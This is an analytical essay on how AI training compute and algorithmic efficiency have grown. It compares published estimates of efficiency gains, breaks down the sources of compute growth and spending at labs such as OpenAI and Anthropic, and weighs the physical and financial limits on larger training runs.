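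To estimate properly how much compute it takes to reduce loss, researchers would need the pretraining compute of each base model, separate from any compute used for reinforcement learning. A single total for all training would be misleading, because o3 used additional compute after pretraining that could not have lowered its base model's loss. Researchers would also need losses per character, so that a change of tokenizer could not distort the trend, and a few models trained with an old method at a new scale, to separate the effect of compute from that of better data and methods.

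## How much accuracy has come from better methods instead of more compute

Developers improved their methods while they enlarged their training runs. To separate the two effects, researchers fix a level of performance and track how much training compute each year's methods need to reach it. If the compute needed falls by half, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. "Algorithmic" is meant loosely here and covers network design, training settings and, in most studies, the choice of training data.

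### The early estimates

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet, which put the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1 percent of ImageNet test photographs. They retrained the newer networks, mostly from public code, and counted the passes over the training images each one needed to reach that accuracy. They then calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the passes by the images per pass and the operations per image.

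By 2019, training a network to match AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute than in 2012, a halving about every 16 months. The most efficient network, EfficientNet-B0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training data and half as many operations per pass.

The factor of 44 depends on arbitrary details. AlexNet had reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that lowers the learning rate in the newer networks, which often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four but barely changed final accuracy. Because the target accuracy dates from 2012, the factor also excludes abilities that no network had then, which Hernandez and Brown thought were probably the larger part of progress.

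For language, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, relied mostly on published results. They collected losses for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, measured on Wikipedia articles and on a standard collection of newspaper text. They then fitted a version of Hoffmann's scaling law in which better methods act like extra parameters and extra data:

effective N = N × e^(at), effective D = D × e^(bt)

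Here t is time in years, and a and b are the rates of progress. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b even if developers never enlarge their models. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Growth in compute still contributed more to the improvement over the period than better methods did.

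As in the ImageNet regressions, methods and compute advanced together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Parker Whitfill argued in a 2025 note that correcting for this could shrink the total estimated gain by about a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues also tried around 90 versions of their formula. The version they chose keeps the scaling exponents fixed, but versions that let them vary fitted nearly as well, so the data don't show whether new methods saved the same proportion of compute at every scale.

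### A sixfold gain from linked benchmarks

The technique behind the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a faster rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k measures how much capability rises with compute under one training recipe, and b measures the quality of the recipe. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Members of a family share a recipe and differ in size, so differences in method can't distort the slope. The average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The yearly saving is therefore

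e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability halves in under five months.

This estimate ranges from 1 to 50, mostly because k differs between the three model families. The estimated yearly saving in compute is 5-fold using the original Llama models, 4-fold using Llama 2, and 20-fold using Llama 3.1. Capability rose more slowly with compute in the Llama 3.1 family, so the formula gives better recipes a larger share of the frontier's progress. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

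Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year in total, so by the central estimate better methods account for a little over half of the rise. But this estimate includes more kinds of improvement than the studies of pretraining loss do. Benchmark scores also benefit from reinforcement learning and from long written reasoning, which uses compute every time someone runs the model. A 2025 estimate equates the switch to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Some of the sixfold saving in training compute may therefore reflect a shift of compute from training to use.

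### Experiments with old and new methods

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training old and new designs themselves. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) began with ablations, which remove or reverse one improvement at a time. They replaced parts of a small modern Transformer with older equivalents and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a given loss.

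Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions, including the one from switching to the Transformer from its predecessor, gave a factor of 21.7, but a model with every improvement achieved only 7.9, apparently because some improvements overlap. Including rough estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers raised the total to about 76. The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a reduction by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

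Patel and Han measured how much of the gain came from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb is far larger, and its makers trained a classifier to pick out useful text. Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss is a poor measure for comparing models trained on different text.

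Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement seemed mostly independent, since separate contributions from data and model explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. If the savings multiply, the total reduction is a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year.

At this scale, choosing better text mattered more than designing better networks, but the exact split is less certain. Gundlach and colleagues judged from earlier work that most historical web datasets are within a factor of three of each other, though the makers of one recent dataset claim a tenfold gain. Part of the difference may come from the choice of test, because a filter that selects text for its effect on benchmarks will look especially good on them.

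### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Period | What stays fixed | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012 to 2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012 to 2023 | Loss on standard texts | 2.8 times (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 2012 to 2023 | Loss on web text | 1.5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2012 to 2023 | Loss on web text | 2.1 times |
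| Patel and Han | 2019 to 2025 | Score on ten easy benchmarks | 1.9 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Up to 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 6 times (1 to 50) |

The controlled experiments give the lowest estimates of how much language models have gained from better methods. They isolate the effect of a method well, but they cover only published improvements and use tiny models. The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight V100 chips. The higher estimates come from comparing real models across years. These comparisons include the effects of everything developers did, along with any errors in the estimates of the models' compute.

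Small experiments can overstate or understate a method's value, and Patel and Han suspect that theirs overstate the value of filtering. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a great deal, while a large model can still learn from mediocre text.

For model design, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. As networks and computing clusters grow, training becomes unstable, or the chips run out of memory. Much architecture research has gone into fixing these failures. Such a fix saves almost no compute in a small run that would have worked anyway, but without it a very large run might not finish.

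### Savings that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found most of their missing factor by comparing Transformers with LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modeling before 2017 and process text one token at a time. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. With C as training compute in FLOP, the excess losses were

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

early Transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

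The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage widens. Setting the two formulas equal shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer:

| Transformer's compute | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 14 times |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 130 times |
| 10²² FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,300 times |

Suppose the field moves from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP to a Transformer trained with 10²² FLOP, a millionfold increase in compute. An LSTM would have needed 1.3 billion times its original compute to improve as much, or 1,300 times the compute used to train the Transformer.

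If developers switch to the Transformer first, the switch contributes a factor of 14, and the millionfold growth in compute that follows contributes the other 93 million. If they first build bigger LSTMs and switch at the end, the growth in compute contributes a factor of a million and the switch contributes 1,300. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 13 percent of the gain in the first case and 34 percent in the second, although both start and end with the same models. A factor of about 93 comes from combining the method with the compute, and no accounting rule can assign it to either alone.

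Only the first row of the table lies within the range of the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, added other improvements, and got a total saving of a factor of 3,360, within a factor of seven of the older estimate. About 88 percent of it, on a logarithmic scale, came from the Transformer and from Hoffmann's advice on balancing model size and data. But widening or narrowing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter can move the total to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, even with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The calculation also assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's older advice exactly, but GPT-3's actual split between model size and data wasted less compute than that advice would have.

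Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers with the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

Frequent measurement reduces the problem. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare each new model with the previous generation's scaling curve. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. If the company instead tests its 2026 methods at the 2025 budget, it might find that the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP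 to match them, a gain of 2.5-fold.

The difference is modest for a single year because compute only tripled in that time. Over ten such years, the difference would compound to a factor of about 18.

### Kaplan's statement and the case for scale

In the article that released Anthropic's loss curve, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because researchers need compute to find better methods.

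Kaplan cited reinforcement learning as a method that had clearly raised practical ability, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Anthropic did not disclose which new algorithms each Claude model used or how much each contributed, according to the same report.

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models came from training runs of the size used in 2024, which supports Kaplan's claim. If methods improved sixfold a year, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2026 would match one trained with 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in mid-2024. Nobody is known to have attempted a run that large at that time.

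Whether methods "dominated" is harder to check, because it depends on how fast Anthropic's own training compute grew, which the company has not disclosed. In a simple model where the two gains multiply, the one with the larger yearly factor contributes more. Suppose compute grew fivefold a year, as it has for the industry's largest runs. Methods would then account for 53 percent of the progress if efficiency grew sixfold a year, but 39 percent if it grew 2.8-fold, the older estimate. The uncertainty about efficiency is therefore large enough to change whether methods or compute contributed more.

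Scale may also matter more than this split suggests. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may come from steady growth in compute, which makes a few old inventions more valuable. By their estimate, a decade of new algorithms would have given a developer still working with 10¹⁶ FLOP only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law. They add that a method whose benefits appear only in large runs is hard to discover without them, so a limit on compute could slow research as well as training.

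This argument is strongest for the years up to 2023, when their study ends. It depends heavily on the Transformer, which every leading developer had adopted well before then. Their experiments don't cover the reinforcement learning that Kaplan emphasizes, so the argument may or may not apply to it. Unlike them, Kaplan has access to the relevant records for Anthropic's models, so his account of those models deserves more weight, even without published numbers.

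### Whether efficiency lowers the demand for compute

A more efficient method lets a developer reach the same accuracy with less compute. It also lets the developer buy more accuracy with the compute already available. Take GPT-3's budget of 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, Besiroglu's scaling exponent of 0.178 and a new method that makes every operation worth six:

| Choice | Compute | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
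| Old method | 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.175 |
| New method, same accuracy | 5.3 × 10²² FLOP | 0.175 |
| New method, same budget | 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.127 |
| New method, five times the budget | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.096 |

With better methods, a developer who wants only to match GPT-3's accuracy will use 83 percent less compute, while one who keeps the old compute budget will get a lower loss instead. Economists call it a rebound when people respond to an efficiency gain by using more of a resource than they now need for the same result.

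The size of the rebound depends on what extra accuracy is worth. Suppose the price of computing stays the same and the developer picks the budget that maximizes the model's value minus its training cost. The same scaling law then gives three quite different responses to a sixfold gain in efficiency:

| Value of a lower loss | Change in compute |
|---|---|
| Every cut of 0.01 is worth the same | 24 percent less |
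| Every halving of the excess loss adds the same amount of money | No change |
| Every halving of the excess loss doubles the model's value | 47 percent more |

Compute falls in the top row because the new method has already made the easiest improvements, so an extra operation lowers the loss by less than it used to. It rises in the bottom row because a better model is worth so much more that further gains justify the extra compute. More efficient methods therefore increase compute only if the value of accuracy rises steeply as the loss gets small.

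Methods with better scaling exponents also give developers more reason to enlarge their models. Halving the excess loss takes about 31,000 times the compute with an LSTM's exponent and about 2,400 times with an early Transformer's, which is still a very large increase.

Developers kept seeking higher accuracy as their methods improved. Between 2012 and 2023, language models became about 22,000 times more efficient while their training compute grew about ten-millionfold, according to estimates that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Training runs would have shrunk if developers had been content with the accuracy of 2012.

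This doesn't show that efficiency caused the growth, because developers might have increased their budgets just as fast, or faster, with worse methods. Patel and Han offer more direct support for a causal link, since some of the model improvements they describe work by making larger training runs possible. Without stable training and efficient use of memory, developers could not have made good use of the additional compute, however much they were willing to pay.

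When the accuracy target is fixed, savings can be very large. Hernandez and Brown describe a public contest to train an image classifier to a set accuracy as cheaply as possible. In less than a year, entrants cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60 through better methods, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the chips.

Anthropic's disclosure is the best recent evidence against a full rebound in the size of training runs, because the company evidently did not use all of its savings to make each model's training run as large as possible.

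Anthropic may have used additional compute for research instead of larger training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their ideas. In Tadepalli's formula, doubling research labor alone raises the pace of progress by only 46 percent, while doubling both labor and research compute doubles it. This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement of what Anthropic bought, but it shows how total demand for compute could keep rising even if individual training runs stopped growing.

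## What paid for the added compute and what it was used for

A developer can increase the compute used in a training run by using more chips, running them for longer or switching to faster ones. Faster chips come onto the market whether or not an AI company wants a better model, but the company has to decide to use more chips or run them for longer. Measuring how much each source contributed to the growth in compute therefore helps to separate developers' decisions from progress in hardware.

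### More chips, longer runs and faster hardware

Epoch AI estimated how fast each source grew from 2018 onward, for models among the ten largest by training compute:

| Source | Growth per year (10th to 90th percentile) | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times (1.50 to 1.91) | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times (1.37 to 1.71) | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times (1.36 to 1.48) | 27% |

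The shares are logarithmic because the three factors multiply. Their product is 3.6, below the 4.2-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured directly for this group. The gap arises because developers who report one of these details often leave out another. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year.

The ranking is fairly stable. Among the five largest models alone, the share from extra chips rises to 48 percent. Utilization may also have added a little, about 1.1 times a year, but figures were available for only 22 models.

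Faster chips alone would have doubled training compute about every 24 months, which is close to the 21-month doubling time before 2010. Nearly three-quarters of the growth since 2018 came from using more chips and running them longer, which costs more.

### The same growth in dollars

Epoch AI's dashboard reports that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Multiplying the two gives

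3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

which is close to the measured fivefold growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that growth is higher spending. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth in notable models since 2010 to spending.

The match is partly coincidence, because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip-price trend in 2023. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A separate Epoch AI analysis uses a slower rate of 1.35 times a year, which would give growth of 4.7 times. Outsiders also tend to calculate the cost of a run from its chips or its operations, so the cost figures partly depend on the compute figures.

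Two individual runs suggest that costs rose more slowly than compute. MIT put GPT-3 at $4.6 million or more, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts Grok 4 at about $500 million. Over the five years between them, cost grew 2.5 times a year and compute 4.2 times a year. The two cost estimates may not cover the same things, but if they are comparable, higher spending would account for nearly two-thirds of the growth in compute.

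### Means and motives

Cheap graphics processors and willing investors explain how developers could afford larger training runs. In 2024, OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and took in about $3.7 billion in revenue, so outside money must have paid for much of the compute. But cheaper chips and ample funding don't explain why developers chose larger runs, since they could have trained the same models as before and kept the savings.

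Evidence about motive is harder to find. Epoch AI suggests that developers in the 2010s noticed deep learning improving with scale and "pushed to increase performance" with growing clusters of processors, though it is not confident in this explanation of the trend. In *Turning compute into intelligence*, Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, describes the team's job as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models". The interview appeared in Air Street Press, an investor's publication. His description is a direct statement of purpose, but "smarter" could mean many things besides a lower loss, and companies have an obvious reason to describe their spending this way.

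Expected revenue is another motive, and it has become much stronger. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, with especially strong demand for coding and agents. This motive is consistent with the accuracy explanation, since customers pay more for models that get more things right. But it changes what counts as accuracy, because a company seeking revenue will improve the answers customers care about, by whichever method is cheapest.

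Developers' choices are more informative than their statements when better answers no longer require a larger training run, as was the case for OpenAI in 2025.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI attributes this to post-training, the reinforcement learning and other training done after pretraining. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made post-training much more productive, so developers could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining.

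In an illustrative example from Epoch AI, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same result by spending only $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training. The tenfold reduction in pretraining spending is a rough figure and depends on the benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experimental compute and training data. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. Competition therefore favored a smaller run, though people usually cite it as a reason for ever-larger ones. OpenAI's choice fits the view that it wanted better answers and treated compute as one way to get them, more than the view that companies enlarge their runs for the sake of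 size.

Reinforcement learning explains little of the growth in compute up to early 2025, because at first it added little to the total. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, including the December 2024 preview of o3, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training used between 1 and 30 percent as much compute as training the base model. Yet o3 scored far higher on benchmarks than GPT-4o, with almost the same pretraining loss.

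The saving could not last if compute for training after pretraining kept growing tenfold every four months, as one estimate cited by Epoch AI has it. At that rate, if it starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute, it equals pretraining compute in eight months. Once the two are equal, tripling the compute used after pretraining roughly doubles the total for the run. Epoch AI concluded that such growth could continue for little more than a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5.

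The prediction seems to have been right. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database, reported on December 2, 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimated training compute of any model, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is nearly twice the estimate for Grok 4, the previous highest.

A dollar spent on reinforcement learning also buys fewer operations than one spent on pretraining. The model has to generate long answers before it can learn from them, and chips run well below their peak speed while generating text. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, it gives a range of 5 to 20 percent in one place and 1 to 10 percent in another. At the middle of these ranges, a dollar of reinforcement learning buys between a half and a seventh as many operations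 as a dollar of pretraining. A company that shifts its budget toward reinforcement learning can therefore spend more while its training compute, counted in FLOP, stays flat.

It also becomes less clear how to count training compute when a large model generates training data for a small one. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one, and there is no settled convention.

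### Smaller models trained for longer

Developers also use extra training compute to make models cheaper to run. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with half the parameters costs about half as much to serve. The smaller model can match the larger model's loss if it trains on more data than the compute-optimal amount for its size.

Besiroglu's scaling law gives a price for this. The first row below is the compute-optimal model for GPT-3's training budget, and the other two rows have the same predicted loss:

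| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Compute per token served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 billion | 1.0 trillion | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| 26.5 billion | 2.5 trillion | 94 | 1.26 | 0.5 |
| 13.2 billion | 17.7 trillion | 1,340 | 4.5 | 0.25 |

Halving the model adds 26 percent to the training compute, or about 8 × 10²² FLOP, and saves 5.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP on every token served. This lowers total compute once the model has served more than 1.5 trillion tokens. For a company with a billion users, that is 1,500 tokens, or around a thousand words, per user. Halving the model again lowers total compute below that of the middle option only after about 38 trillion tokens served, because the smaller model needs an enormous amount of training text to make up for its approximation error. The last row also extrapolates far beyond the training runs behind the formula.

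In this case a developer spends more training compute with no gain in accuracy. This is an alternative cause of the growth in compute, but a limited one. Going from the top row to the bottom multiplies training compute by 4.5, which is about eleven months of growth at fivefold per year. For this cause to keep contributing, developers would have to raise the ratio of tokens to parameters every year, and each increase would take more compute than the last.

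Serving costs can also make a training run smaller. Epoch AI mentions them as another possible reason OpenAI kept GPT-5's pretraining modest, but is unsure how much they mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it (trained a small model to imitate the large one).

### Where the laboratories' compute goes

A company uses a small part of its compute for the final training run of the model it releases. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development, including training, and $1.8 billion on inference (running models for users) in 2024. The estimate is based on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so it includes a projected final quarter. It also depends on a guess about how OpenAI's accountants spread research costs over several years.

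The largest final run was GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the geometric middle of each range gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

All the final runs for released models together came to about $500 million, or roughly 7 percent of OpenAI's compute spending that year.

Denain and Wu compared this with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed their research spending:

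| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went to experiments, models that the companies never released, and generating training data. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often, between jobs and after failures.

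Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 percent, which is a lower bound because the spending total still includes research on them.

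OpenAI has since shifted a larger share of its compute toward serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that research and inference used roughly equal parts of its compute in 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers.

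Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Yet most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. On rented H100s, a run of that size costs about $170 million, or 2 percent of the half-year compute bill. Reinforcement learning would add to that, but even a run costing several times as much would leave most of the research budget for other things.

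Anthropic chose the size of its typical training run in 2026 and was not forced into it by a lack of money. The company bought much more compute and used much of it to look for better methods. Tadepalli argues that this helps explain its progress. METR attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself, but Tadepalli's model lowers that share to under half once it accounts for the additional research compute the company would have had reason to buy.

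Research spending is fairly good evidence that a company wants better or cheaper models later, because it does nothing for today's customers. It doesn't show which of the two the company wants, since an experiment that makes training more efficient helps equally with raising accuracy and lowering costs.

### The laboratories' share of the world's chips

Researchers compare fleets of different chips in H100-equivalents. They divide each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100 (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026), so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

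OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly 17 times as many as two years earlier. Its power capacity rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, and it is the only leading developer to have published this figure over time. Epoch AI's median estimates for Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) bring the total for the five companies to 6.1 million H100 equivalents. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because outsiders don't know how much of the parent company's hardware each laboratory can use.

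Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. The five laboratories therefore used between 38 and 51 percent of the world's working AI chips, and OpenAI alone used 11 to 15 percent. Much of the rest ran other workloads, such as social media recommendations. Because so many chips are in other hands, the leading developers have room to grow faster than the industry for a few years.

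### How much longer runs can grow

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of each year's new capacity doubles annually. That share cannot keep doubling indefinitely, but the limit is further away than the growth rate suggests.

An H100 running at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak for a year performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations, so Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP took about 40,000 chip-years. The world added roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so the training run equaled 0.3 percent of a year's output from that new capacity. If that share doubled every year, it would reach about 10 percent in 2030 and pass 100 percent around the end of 2033. Total supply therefore allows fivefold annual growth in training compute through 2030 but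 not into the mid-2030s.

Other limits come sooner. One is the length of a run. Epoch AI found that frontier language models have trained for about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. A developer who starts earlier gets more computing time before a given release date but has to use older chips and older methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L is worth

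L × e^(−gL)

which is highest when L = 1/g. With methods improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If methods improve sixfold a year, as the highest central estimate of algorithmic progress suggests, the best length is under six months. Epoch AI expected the trend to reach its limit in May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, fivefold growth would slow to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

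The size of a single data center is another limit on training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. If training runs also get 1.4 times longer each year, training compute could grow 4.6-fold a year, close to the old trend. Once runs stop getting longer, developers would have to spread each run over several sites to exceed 3.3-fold growth.

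The largest known site in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A three-month training run using the whole site at 40 percent utilization could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁷ operations. That is five times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra and almost exactly on the fivefold growth line for December 2026. The hardware for a run of that size therefore exists, but the owners of such sites have other uses for the chips, and SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

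The estimate for GPT-6 Astra suggests that growth has already slowed. From Grok 4 in July 2025 to September 2026, the record for training compute grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year, leaving GPT-6 Astra about 3.5 times below the level that fivefold annual growth would have reached. However, roughly half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models, so a larger run may be missing.

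Epoch AI thinks the trends in compute, cost and power are likely to continue through 2030. The data centers now being built support this for about the next two years. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so most of the sites for 2028 are already known. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. That would be slower growth than the recent doubling every seven months, though another site could overtake Hyperion first. Final training runs have also used a small part of the leading companies' compute, so a company that wanted a much bigger run could give it a larger share.

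The best argument for an earlier slowdown is financial. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at nearly $700 billion for 2026, and Epoch AI expected total spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion, almost 1 percent of world output. This spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction.

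So far, the leading developers' compute has grown faster than everyone else's. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples, so their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they can keep quadrupling only if the whole industry does. With chip performance per dollar improving 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year, world spending would have to grow about threefold a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to roughly $8 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically.

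Serving customers uses chips that could otherwise train models. Rental prices per chip-hour rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The more a chip can earn by serving users, the more it costs to use it for training. But customers' spending also pays for new chips, so strong demand could hold back training runs in the short term and make larger ones possible later.

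Even with a constant budget, training compute would keep growing for a time, because companies would add chips to those they already have and each new generation would be faster. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects AI systems to take over more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up gains in capability even if training runs hardly grow.
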